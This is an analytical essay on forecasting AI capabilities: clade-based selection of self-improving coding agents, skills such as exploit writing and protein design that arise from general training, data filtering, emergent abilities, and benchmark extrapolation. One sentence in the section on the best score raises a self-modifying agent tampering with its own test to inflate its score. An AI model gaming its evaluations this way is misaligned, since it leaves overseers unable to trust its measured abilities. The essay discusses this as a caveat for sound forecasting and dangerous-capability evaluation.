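If a weak agent can have strong descendants, its own score is the wrong thing to select on. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tried to estimate an agent's potential from its *clade*, which consists of the agent and all its descendants. In its simplest form, the quantity they want is

$$\mathrm{CMP}(a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'\in C(a)}U(a')\right]$$

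Here $C(a)$ is the clade of agent $a$ when the search ends, and $U(a')$ is the share of tasks that agent $a'$ can solve. CMP, or clade metaproductivity, is the expected score of the clade's best member.

Nobody knows this value during the search, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates it by the clade's pooled success rate so far:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CMP}}(a)=\frac{\text{tests passed by the clade}}{\text{all tests taken by the clade}}$$

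Suppose agent A passes six of ten tests, but its descendants pass only eight of 40. Agent B passes three of ten, and its descendants pass 24 of 40. Agent A has the higher individual score, but B's clade (B and its descendants) passes 54% of its tests, compared with 28% for A's, so this method favours B as the next parent. The choice is partly random, so that clades with few test results still get a chance.

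After each search finished, Wang and colleagues checked the estimate by correlating it with the best score any of the agent's descendants had reached. They excluded the agent's own tests from the estimate, along with the branch containing the best descendant, because including that branch would have revealed the score being predicted. They made the same comparison for the Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA, an earlier system that always edits its best agent, using each agent's own score as the prediction. The weighted correlations give more influence to predictions based on more tests.

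| Prediction | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own score (SICA) | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Own score (Darwin Gödel Machine) | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| Clade's success rate (Huxley-Gödel Machine) | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

The clade's success rate was the better predictor in every column. A correlation of 0.778 accounts for about 61% of the variation in the best descendants' scores, and one of 0.285 for about 8%. But the unweighted correlation of 0.512 on SWE-bench accounts for about 26%, so the accuracy depends a good deal on how one measures it. The comparison is also less direct because the three methods made their predictions on different search trees.

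A more basic limitation of the estimate as a forecast is that it cannot identify a weak new agent that will eventually have excellent descendants. An agent without children is the only member of its clade, so its estimate is just its own success rate. The method can recognise a promising ancestor only after some of its descendants have done well.

The method helped the search modestly. With 800 task evaluations each, the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7% on a 60-task version of SWE-bench and the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 53.3%, a difference of two tasks. The difference in computing time was larger, with the Huxley-Gödel Machine using 517 processor-hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine using 1,231. Part of that reduction came from running edits and tests in parallel and testing agents one task at a time, rather than from better prediction.

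Later papers changed different parts of the process. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) chooses parents by comparing agents in pairs instead of giving each an absolute score. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) kept the clade-based choice of parents but showed the editing agent more evidence, such as how an agent from another line had handled the same task. With the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, it raised the Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.3% by changing only the scaffold. An agent's prospects therefore depend on the editing procedure as well as on its own code, and the record of its past descendants may predict future ones poorly when that procedure improves.

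### Why the best score is a poor forecast

The highest score in an archive understates what the archive can soon produce if a lower-scoring agent is closer to a breakthrough. As a rough indication of how much this can matter, the greedy experiment, which always built on the current best agent, finished about ten points below the full system on SWE-bench and eight points below on Polyglot.

Many unpromising agents can also add up to a substantial chance of progress. The Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run produced about 40 agents that could still edit code. If one edit to each of 40 such agents had an independent 2% chance of starting a line of agents that eventually beat the current best, there would be about a 55% chance that at least one line succeeded. The 2% is invented, and nobody has measured the real figure, but a forecaster who dismissed each agent separately would miss the combined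 chance.

A new model can raise an agent's score without any further search. When Zhang and colleagues replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, their best SWE-bench agent improved from 50.0% to 59.5%, while the starting agent scored 19.0%, slightly less than before. Someone who tested the new model only in the starting agent would have missed this gain.

The best score can overstate what the best agent can do. On the Polyglot benchmark, the top agent scored 38.0% on the tasks used to select it but 30.7% on the full benchmark, while the starting agent scored about 14% on both. Choosing the highest of many noisy scores tends to pick an agent that was partly lucky, and an agent that has tampered with its test may score higher still. A forecaster needs to retest the best agent on new tasks and separately estimate what the other agents in the archive could lead to.

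An agent's own score and its clade's success rate measure only skills that the benchmark tests. A more precise file-editing tool or a habit of retrying after failure may also help with many other tasks. An archived agent with a low coding score could therefore be the strongest at something nobody measured, which is a reason to test a sample of the archive for dangerous capabilities and not only the highest-scoring agent.

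## Skills that general training gave to large models

The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors changed the program around a language model but not the model itself. Developers train large models on such a broad mixture of text and tasks that the models may pick up skills the developers did not have in mind. To show that a skill arose this way, researchers need to know what the training contained and, ideally, to have a second model trained without some of it. Researchers know what the training contained for some small models, but outsiders depend mostly on the developer's account for the largest ones.

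### Games that improved mathematics

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models to play three games and then tested them on mathematics and science. The games were tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a tiny version of poker with three cards) and a simple negotiation. One model played both sides, so its opponent improved whenever it did. The model wrote out its reasoning before each move, but the reward depended only on the result: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The training included no mathematics problems.

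Some roles in these games are easier to win from than others, so the researchers compared each result with the usual result for that role:

$$A = R - b, \qquad b \leftarrow \alpha b + (1-\alpha)R$$

Here $R$ is the result, $b$ is a running average of results for that role in that game, $\alpha$ sets how slowly the average changes, and $A$ is the signal the model learns from. Suppose the first player in tic-tac-toe averages 0.3 and the second averages −0.3. A win then counts as 0.7 for the first player and 1.3 for the second. Without this correction, training on the same games harmed reasoning instead of improving it. The models' written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and their score on general reasoning fell from 44% to 40%.

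The table gives average scores on eight tests, six of which are in mathematics. The imitation column is for models trained to copy 25,000 games played by a larger model.

| Model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
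| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The first three are base models, which have had little training beyond predicting text, and they gained between 8.0 and 10.5 points. The other two had already had further training and gained 2.0 and 1.4 points. This would make sense if the games mostly taught habits of reasoning that later training also teaches. Kuhn poker alone raised the smallest model to 43.4, and the other two games added only 1.1 points.

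Liu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to look for such habits in 290 game records and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the model they were studying worked through separate cases in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions. These habits became more common as the mathematics scores rose, which fits the explanation but doesn't prove that the habits caused the gains.

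Earlier work had suggested that even meaningless rewards can strengthen useful habits a base model already has. Liu and colleagues tested this by training a model against an opponent that moved at random, and the model did not improve. Training against fixed opponents helped at first, but the gains in reasoning levelled off. The model trained against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite went from winning none of its games to winning 62.5%, which suggests that it had learned to exploit that opponent.

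Under self-play, by contrast, the model's win rate against a slightly earlier version of itself stayed between 50.9% and 52.3% at all three reported stages. Someone watching only that figure would have seen no sign that the model was improving at mathematics.

None of the comparison models in this experiment received the same amount of training on mathematics, so the results show that a skill can improve without being targeted, but not that this works better than training directly on it. A rough comparison favours direct training. The DeepSeek model, which had already been trained on reasoning tasks, scored 60.4 before playing any games, while the slightly larger Qwen model scored 49.6 after playing them. The two models also differed in other ways.

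General training also transferred to games. An instruction-tuned model won 57.6% of its matches against Gemini 2.0 Flash across six games, close to the 59.5% won by a model trained on three of them. In negotiation, the instruction-tuned model won 46.2%, more than the 39.1% won by a model trained only on that game. However, the game training lasted just 400 steps and started from a base model that won only 15.6%.

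The researchers had chosen tic-tac-toe to develop spatial reasoning, poker for probability and negotiation for strategy. When the specialised models played one another, these skills transferred as expected. The tic-tac-toe model, for example, was best at Snake, and the poker model was best at a dice game. Against Gemini, however, the tic-tac-toe model won only slightly more Snake games than the poker model (28.1% compared with 27.7%). The negotiation model won 98.6% of its dice games against Gemini but only 1.1% against the other specialists. A forecaster may therefore predict the right skill but be wrong about how it will affect the results of a particular test.

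*Absolute Zero* (2025) describes a related method that uses programming tasks instead of games. A language model proposes a short program and an input, and a computer runs the program to check that it works and to find the output. The system can then hide one part and ask the model to recover it. If the program doubles a number and adds one, the model might have to predict the output for 3, find the input that gives 7, or write the program from several examples. The system also stores these tasks and uses them as examples when the model proposes new ones. The model still starts with what it learned from human text in its original training, so "zero data" refers only to the later practice.

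### Where Mythos's hacking skills came from

Anthropic has published no comparison of this kind for Claude Mythos Preview. It has published only a statement by Carlini and colleagues, in April 2026, that they did not explicitly train the model's hacking abilities and that these arose as "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy."

A cyberattack usually requires someone to find a weakness in a program and then write an *exploit*, code that uses the weakness to do something unauthorised. Epoch AI, a research group, gathered about fifteen cyber benchmarks and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in writing exploits. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic was most concerned that the model could turn weaknesses into usable building blocks and combine them into a complete attack.

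General improvement could produce a sudden gain in a model's ability to carry out exploits. Suppose an exploit takes ten steps and all of them must succeed. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete about 11% of its exploits. If better coding and reasoning raise that rate to 95%, it will complete about 60%. A large jump in completed attacks is therefore weak evidence that anyone trained the model to attack.

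The rival explanation is that Anthropic trained Mythos directly on cyberattacks using reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success. Hacking suits this method well because there is plenty of open-source software to practise on, and checking automatically whether an exploit worked is far easier than writing one. Anthropic also already had tools for running coding agents in isolation, and it could have turned its safety tests of hacking ability into training tasks. Mythos improved most in hacking, considerably in software engineering and less in most other areas, as one would expect if hacking had been a target.

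These arguments show that direct training would have been practical and would probably have worked, but not that Anthropic did it. Anthropic knows what its training contained and outside critics don't, so its statement deserves more weight. But the word "explicitly" in that statement is consistent with several kinds of training. The model might have seen no selected security tasks, or it might have practised on broad collections of coding tasks that happened to include finding and reproducing security flaws. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a news report, states that the company didn't train the model on security-related tasks, which goes further than Anthropic's wording supports.

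The most useful evidence would be a list of the reinforcement learning tasks and what each one rewarded. If no task rewarded a working exploit or any large part of one, the direct-training explanation would be wrong. If many did, calling the skill untargeted would be misleading, even if Anthropic included those tasks to teach the model to defend software.

Saved checkpoints could also help distinguish the two accounts. Anthropic's would be supported if hacking skill rose steadily with general coding skill, including in periods with no security tasks, while a jump soon after security tasks entered the training would support the rival account. The cleanest test would be to repeat the training without those tasks.

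If another company trained a smaller model directly on cyberattacks and it matched Mythos, that result would be less informative. It would show that direct training is sufficient, but Anthropic could still have reached the same skill another way.

### What remained after Moonshot removed security data

The Chinese company Moonshot has published a comparison of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro with and without security data. According to Maier's (2026) summary of Moonshot's account in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting security weaknesses as the company scaled up training. Moonshot traced this to security-related material in its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed the security data from both stages for the version whose weights it would publish, but kept ordinary coding tasks.

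The company then tested the models on recently disclosed weaknesses in software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js, with the software's protections switched on. An agent received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the agent's choice. The model trained with the security data solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the filtered model solved 81.0%. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%.

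The share of the rise that survived the filtering is

$$\frac{81.0-33.3}{90.5-33.3}=\frac{47.7}{57.2}\approx 0.83$$

Most of the improvement on this test therefore did not depend on the data that Moonshot removed. This is better evidence that general training produces hacking skill than anything published about Mythos, because it compares two versions of the same model. Developers can't assume that removing the obvious hacking material will keep a strong coding model from writing exploits.

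The 83% doesn't measure how much of the skill general training caused, because general coding practice and security practice may teach some of the same things. If they do, removing either one alone would have a small effect. Moonshot compared a model that had both with one that had only general practice. To separate the two effects, it would also need to train Kimi K3 on the security tasks without the extra general training. If that model scored 75%, for example, security practice alone would have raised the score by nearly 42 points, even though removing it from the full mixture lowered the score by only 9.5.

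The filter may also have missed some of the relevant data. An explanation of a memory error can teach a model how to exploit the error without mentioning an attack. If much of this material stayed in, the experiment underestimates how much security data matters. A broad filter could also remove useful lessons about low-level programming, and some of the lost points would then come from weaker general coding rather than from the missing security data.

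Filtering also came late in the model's development. Moonshot's Kimi blog describes K3.1 Pro as a version of K3 with much more post-training, run jointly across hundreds of subject areas. The new model therefore started with K3's existing knowledge. In an evaluation by UK and US government testers, published by NIST, the US standards agency, K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. The later training may have helped the new model use the knowledge of attacks it inherited from K3.

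The share of the rise that survived also depends on how the test is scored. If every task were equally hard and the three attempts were independent, the overall results would imply success rates per attempt of about 54% for the unfiltered model, 43% for the filtered one and 13% for K3. Measured by those rates, about 72% of the rise survived. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so these are not estimates of the true rates, but they show how allowing several attempts can make two strong models look more alike.

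With 100 independent tasks, the uncertainty on a difference of 9.5 points would be almost 10 points either way, and with 400 it would be about five. Moonshot designed and ran the test, and outsiders can't inspect the tasks or repeat the comparison. They can test the filtered model on other benchmarks once they have the published weights, but they would need the unfiltered version to measure the filter's effect.

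The unfiltered model's hacking skill was at least partly targeted, because its reinforcement learning included security tasks. Whatever Moonshot's purpose in adding those tasks, they are hard to reconcile with Maier's statement that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose. The filtered model's skill is a better example of an untargeted capability, because Moonshot tried to leave the relevant data out.

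### Filtering facts from the beginning

Removing data can work much better when the dangerous capability depends on specialised facts. In the 2025 study *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The filtered models withstood attempts to restore the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (fragments of text) about biological threats. The researchers observed no loss of unrelated abilities.

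A model that has never read about a pathogen's properties can't easily work them out from general reasoning. An exploit writer needs facts too, but many of them are in the code being attacked. Moonshot's test gave the agent that code and a hint, and the agent needed general programming skill to use them. O'Brien and colleagues found a similar limit to their filtering method, since the filtered models could still use dangerous biological information supplied in the prompt.

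This explanation fits both results, but the studies differ in too many ways to confirm it. The biology models were more than 400 times smaller than Kimi, their data was filtered from the start of training instead of near the end, and the tests measured different things. A better comparison would filter biological facts and hacking material from the same model's training data at the same stage, then test the model with and without the missing information in the prompt.

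### Protein design without a specialised generator

The filtering experiments test what a model can do after developers remove relevant data. OpenAI's protein-design results for GPT-6 instead allow a comparison between a general model and a system built for one job.

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Designers often choose a shape first, then look for a sequence of amino acids that will fold into it. In OpenAI's first laboratory experiment, researchers gave GPT-6.2 the shapes of five target proteins and marked where a new protein should attach. The model wrote programs to design small proteins that would fit. 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026) describes one case in which the model first proposed how the new protein and its target might interact, then wrote and ran code to explore suitable shapes and amino acids.

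Specialised models did part of the work, according to *GPT設計蛋白質 35個測出結合訊號* (羅, 2026). SolubleMPNN supplied the amino-acid sequences, and others helped choose which candidates to test. OpenAI's partner Onava then made and tested 322 candidates, of which 35 (10.9%) showed signs of binding to their targets.

The number of hits varied by target: 18 for IL-17A, eight for VEGF-A, five for PD-L1, three for IL-7Rα and one for TrkA. If the designs had been divided equally among the five targets, the success rates would have ranged from about 28% to less than 2%. The average is therefore a poor predictor of how well the model would do on a new target.

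RFdiffusion, a specialised model for designing protein shapes, achieved 19% in its original paper. That is higher than GPT-6.2's figure, but the two come from separate experiments. A fair comparison would have both models design shapes for the same targets, pass the shapes through the same sequence model and selection process, and test equal numbers in the same laboratory. It would also include simple shapes made by an ordinary program. Without that control, it is hard to tell how much of GPT-6.2's success came from its designs and how much from the specialised tools that completed and selected them.

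In other experiments, GPT-6.2 designed new amino-acid sequences for proteins that already bound to a target. It redesigned the binding loops of six antibody fragments, and 128 of the 182 new versions, or 70%, bound to the target. When it redesigned existing small binding proteins, 75 of 88 new versions bound to MDM2, 26 of 42 to VEGF-A and 8 of 59 to PD-1. These tasks began with a structure known to work, so the higher success rates don't mean that the model is better at designing proteins from scratch.

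The evidence that a general model can beat a specialised one comes mainly from computer tests. In MotifBench, a system must design a protein around a given piece of structure. 凤凰网 reports that a newer internal OpenAI model succeeded 43.7% of the time, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion, while GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. The laboratory results came from GPT-6.2, so they don't confirm the internal model's advantage. RFdiffusion dates from 2023 and may not be the strongest specialised model.

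oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) reports mixed results on other tasks. In designing proteins with a specified overall fold, the OpenAI system succeeded 18.9% of the time and the specialised model Proteina 17.1%. GPT-6.2 led by much more in predicting how small molecules attach to proteins, scoring 93% to DiffDock-L's 50%. But the general models were weak at predicting a protein's full structure from its sequence. oaoage also notes that memorised examples may have affected some benchmark scores. A high score is poor evidence that a model can solve a new problem if the model saw the answer during training.

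OpenAI calls these capabilities "intrinsic" because the models generate designs without calling a specialised biology model. The term describes how the system works in use, so it does not rule out that protein data played a special part in training. A general model trained on thousands of selected protein tasks could also work without an outside design tool.

Before GPT-6, OpenAI had trained GPT-4b micro on protein sequences combined with information about their evolution and function, according to its account of its work with Retro Biosciences. This doesn't show that OpenAI used the same data for GPT-6, but it means we can't safely assume that GPT-6's protein skills came only from broad scientific reading and programming practice. Until OpenAI publishes what protein data and tasks it selected for GPT-6, those skills are better described as general-purpose than as untargeted.

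GPT-4b micro also shows how direct training can help a forecaster. OpenAI found that larger versions trained on more protein data improved predictably on protein benchmarks, so it could try ideas on small models before training the final one. But OpenAI also warned that computer tests of protein models are often of limited value, because better scores may not lead to better laboratory results. A forecaster could therefore have predicted the benchmark scores reliably without knowing how many proteins would bind.

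## Forecasts from scale and benchmark trends

OpenAI could predict the benchmark scores of GPT-4b micro because it had tested smaller versions of the model. Outsiders can make similar forecasts for any skill that several models have attempted. They need only the scores, so the method works the same way whether or not developers trained the models for that skill.

### How to extrapolate a score

A forecast of this kind takes five steps:

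1. Test several models on one benchmark.
2. Give each model a number $x$ for how advanced it is, such as its training compute (the amount of computing that went into training it), its release date, or an index of general ability based on its other test scores.
3. Fit a curve that relates $x$ to the score.
4. Extend the curve to the $x$ that a future model should have.
5. State an interval, for example by refitting the curve to many random resamples of the data and recording how much the prediction moves.

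Forecasters usually choose an S-shaped curve, because a score can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%:

$$\text{score}=\sigma(ax+b), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The data determine $a$ and $b$. Suppose a model at $x=0$ scores 2% and a newer one at $x=1$ scores 12%. The curve through these points predicts 86% at $x=3$. If the newer model's true score is 8%, the prediction falls to 61%, and if it is 16%, the prediction rises to 94%. Errors of four points are common on a test of 100 questions, so low scores are useful for forecasting only if the test is large enough to measure them well.

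Each choice of $x$ has a weakness. Developers often keep their training compute secret. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that instruction tuning and other later training can shift scores substantially without changing pretraining compute. Release dates are public, but a forecast based on them assumes that the whole field will keep its recent pace. A general index is closer to what models can do, but the forecaster must also predict the index.

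### Abilities that appear suddenly

Extrapolation fails when small models score no better than chance and larger ones suddenly succeed. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, on tasks that the models' initial training had not explicitly included. They called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and concluded that nobody could predict these abilities just by extrapolating from smaller models. On one arithmetic test, for example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they had about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and LaMDA models until they had about 68 billion.

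Early failures can mislead even specialists. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meaning, when given a single example. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. Google's much larger PaLM model later succeeded without the major changes they had proposed. The size at which an ability appears also varies between models. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3 (175 billion) and LaMDA (137 billion) did not.

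Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring rule creates many of these jumps. Suppose an answer consists of $L$ tokens, the model gets each one right with probability $p$, and its errors are independent. If only a perfect answer counts, then

$$\text{accuracy}\approx p^{L}$$

Schaeffer and colleagues used arithmetic problems and the GPT-3 family to test whether sudden gains in ability depend on how answers are scored. When they counted the wrong tokens in each answer instead of requiring a perfect one, the models improved smoothly with size. When they kept the strict rule but asked many more questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. Of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, they found that over 92% appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave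 partial credit. They also made image-recognition networks appear to gain an ability suddenly by giving credit only when a network classified several images in a row correctly.

### A task with 30 steps

A 30-step task, like the ten-step exploit described earlier, may count as complete only if every step is right. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete about 4% of such tasks. At 95% per step it will complete 21%, and at 99%, 74%. A model with 80% accuracy per step would complete only about one task in 800, so a test of 100 tasks would probably record no successes. Someone who looks only at completed tasks therefore sees a long period of failure followed by a sudden jump.

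The jump still matters in practice because an attacker needs an exploit that works, and 29 correct steps out of 30 may be useless. Accuracy per step is the better measure for forecasting, but the completion rate is often closer to the harm. Converting accuracy per step into a completion rate magnifies errors. For a 30-step task, a forecast of 97% accuracy per step, give or take two points, implies a completion rate between 21% and 74%.

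The example doesn't explain why accuracy per step improves or when it will reach 99%. Wei and colleagues had considered the scoring explanation in 2022 and found it incomplete because it doesn't explain why the quality of intermediate steps rises above chance. They also pointed to jumps on classification tasks, which have no chain of steps. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice scoring is all-or-nothing too. When they gave LaMDA credit for the probability it assigned to the right option, its jumps disappeared.

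Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not independent. An agent that notices a mistake can retry the step, so it may do better than the formula predicts. One early misunderstanding can also spoil every later step. Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some reported emergent abilities were products of the analysis, not that large models cannot have them.

### The dispute since 2023

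Later experiments found jumps that remain under continuous scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on two multiple-choice exams during training. Accuracy, the probability given to the correct answer, and a measure of prediction error all began to improve only after the model's general error in predicting text fell below a certain level.

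Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that luck in training can produce sudden jumps in capability. They trained hundreds of small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Networks of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets details such as the starting weights. At many sizes, the networks split into a group that succeeded and a group that mostly failed, and the split remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure of error. The share that succeeded rose gradually with size. A researcher who trains only one network at each size may therefore see a sudden jump because the smaller network came from the failing group and the larger one from the successful group.

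Something similar happened with a language model of half a billion parameters. Researchers reset its final layers in 80 different ways and retrained each version on a mixture that included 10% exam questions. Some versions scored close to 0%, while others scored 25% or more. Guessing gives 25%, so the split mainly separated versions that had learned to answer in multiple-choice format from those that hadn't. Learning the format is a much smaller skill than having the knowledge the exam is meant to test.

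*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined ten training runs for each of five sizes of the Pythia language model. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smaller models never learned it, while all the models with 160 million or 410 million parameters did, at different points in training. The probability a model assigned to the correct number stayed very low, then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. These models are tiny by current standards, and each task consisted of a single prompt, so broader skills may emerge less abruptly in large models.

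A November 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, concludes that the choice of metric explains some of the reported jumps in capability but not all. Better measurement can remove the jumps caused by the metric. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes one method, PassUntil, that measures very low success rates finely enough to use small models' results to predict a larger model's chance of solving a task.

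When chance affects whether a model acquires a skill in training, the best available forecast is a probability. If 30% of training runs at a given size would produce the skill, a developer who trains one model has a 30% chance of getting it. Estimating that figure requires many runs, which developers can afford for small models but not for their largest ones.

### Predicting a skill from general factors

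A model family often comes in only three to five sizes, too few to distinguish a jump from a steep curve. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) addressed this by pooling 77 models from 21 families. Three combinations of the models' scores on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming accounted for about 97% of the variation between models. The largest, a kind of general ability, accounted for nearly 80% by itself.

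Their method uses two relationships:

$$S_m \approx \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f, \qquad \text{score}_m \approx \sigma(\beta^{\top} S_m + \alpha)$$

Here $S_m$ holds the factor values of model $m$, and $C_m$ is its training compute. The constants $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$ describe how efficiently its family $f$ turns compute into ability. The weights $\beta$ and the constant $\alpha$ are specific to the skill but the same for every family, so a forecaster can estimate them from all 77 models instead of a handful.

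Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to weaker models and used them to predict the scores of stronger ones. The predictions were accurate on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, including unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. They were also much more accurate than predictions from training compute. The same method predicted GPT-4's scores on two agent benchmarks from weaker models. Ruan and colleagues published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The predictions remained accurate, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to old data because nobody could have adjusted the formulas to suit the new models.

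These formulas predict one score from others, so they don't predict when a skill will arrive. To use them on a new model family, a forecaster needs standard test scores from some of its models, which must be trained first. But the formulas can show that an untested skill has probably already improved. A developer who knows a new model's general scores can estimate its hacking score before running the hacking test, and look more closely if the result differs from the estimate.

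Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the main general factor found in benchmark scores largely reflects model size. The method used to find it also treats measurement errors as differences in ability, so it fits the tests it has seen too closely. A statistical model that separates size, ability and measurement error predicted scores on held-out tests more accurately. Forecasts from general factors are therefore least reliable for skills that depend on something other than general ability, such as training that only some models received.

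### Dates for three agent benchmarks

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used models' release dates to predict their benchmark scores. They fitted a straight line from a model's release date to its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They then fitted an S-shaped curve from that rating to the benchmark score.

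They chose this method partly by *backtesting*, or fitting a curve to older models and checking its predictions for newer ones. The typical error for the best models of each period was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 when they predicted scores directly from dates. Using a general factor instead of the Elo rating reduced the error to 8.2 points, but the scores needed to calculate that factor weren't available for all the leading models. Some of the backtests covered only two months, so those tests provide little evidence about longer forecasts.

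Pimpale and colleagues made separate forecasts for agents with a simple scaffold and with the best published scaffold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with their simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one. The dates in the table are for the best scaffolds, except on RE-Bench, where only scores with little elicitation were available.

| Benchmark | January 2026, simple scaffold | January 2026, best scaffold | Forecast date for a high score | 95% interval |
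|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| RE-Bench (AI research) | 0.73 | – | 1.0, the expert level, in December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 |

The Cybench forecast predicted slower progress than occurred. Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026, essentially saturates that benchmark. If this means a score of at least 90%, models reached that score eight months or more before the central forecast, at the very start of the forecast interval.

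Pimpale and colleagues had warned of an error in this direction. They had fitted their curves mostly to models that improved through larger initial training, while newer models were starting to improve by using more computing to answer each question. They computed their intervals by resampling the existing data, which measures the uncertainty in a past trend but doesn't allow for a change in how developers improve models. One early arrival doesn't show that such intervals are generally too narrow, but it is a reason to take the early end of the interval seriously.

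### From benchmark scores to harm

Benchmarks usually test a model alone, while the risk from misuse depends on what people can do with it. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define *harmful capability uplift* as people's performance on a harmful task with the model, divided by their performance with ordinary tools such as web search. A ratio of 2 means that they did twice as well with the model. Measuring it takes experiments with human participants, which can last months, so they propose estimating it from public benchmarks:

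$$U \approx \beta_1 B_1 + \beta_2 B_2 + \cdots + \beta_n B_n$$

$U$ is the uplift ratio, each $B_i$ is a benchmark score, and researchers would estimate the weights $\beta_i$ from past experiments. Different kinds of harm would need different benchmarks. For cyberattacks, these might be tests of programming and exploit writing. Developers would then need new human trials only as spot checks, or when the predicted uplift passed a threshold.

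Vaccaro and colleagues have not fitted this formula, and their review of past experiments shows that there is little data to fit it to. Of the nine experiments they list, five report uplift ratios, ranging from 0.94 to 2.5, and all five concern biological threats. The only experiment on hacking reports no ratio. Similar experiments can also produce different ratios. Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives a ratio of 2.1 for drafting plans to acquire bioweapons, while its report on the next generation gives 1.5 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the same kind of task.

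The ratio also breaks down in the most worrying case. If people cannot do the task at all without the model, their baseline is zero and the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues would treat that result as grounds for the highest level of scrutiny, but a weighted sum of ordinary benchmark scores can never predict it. If a model gains a dangerous skill that none of the benchmarks reflects, the predicted uplift will stay low and won't trigger the human trial that might have found it.

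### Mythos Preview and the trend in hacking

In June 2026, Epoch AI published an index of hacking ability that combines its fifteen or so cyber benchmarks. Researchers can use the index to test trend forecasting on a dangerous capability. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model exploits weaknesses. ExploitBench, for example, contains 41 real weaknesses in the JavaScript engine V8 and gives partial credit for each of 16 abilities an attacker could gain. Others put an agent in a simulated network and count how many steps of an attack it completes.

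Epoch AI took most of the scores from developers' reports and public leaderboards, and adjusted some because not every task is possible. ExploitGym tests models on 898 weaknesses, but its creators estimate that only 60% to 70% allow the required attack. Epoch AI therefore counted 65%, or about 584 successes, as a perfect score, so a model that succeeded on 292 tasks would get 50% instead of 33%. The benchmarks also allow different numbers of attempts, from one to 16, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

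Epoch AI then compared the models with a straight-line trend that began in early 2025. To express a model's lead in months, one can divide its distance above the line by the line's monthly rise:

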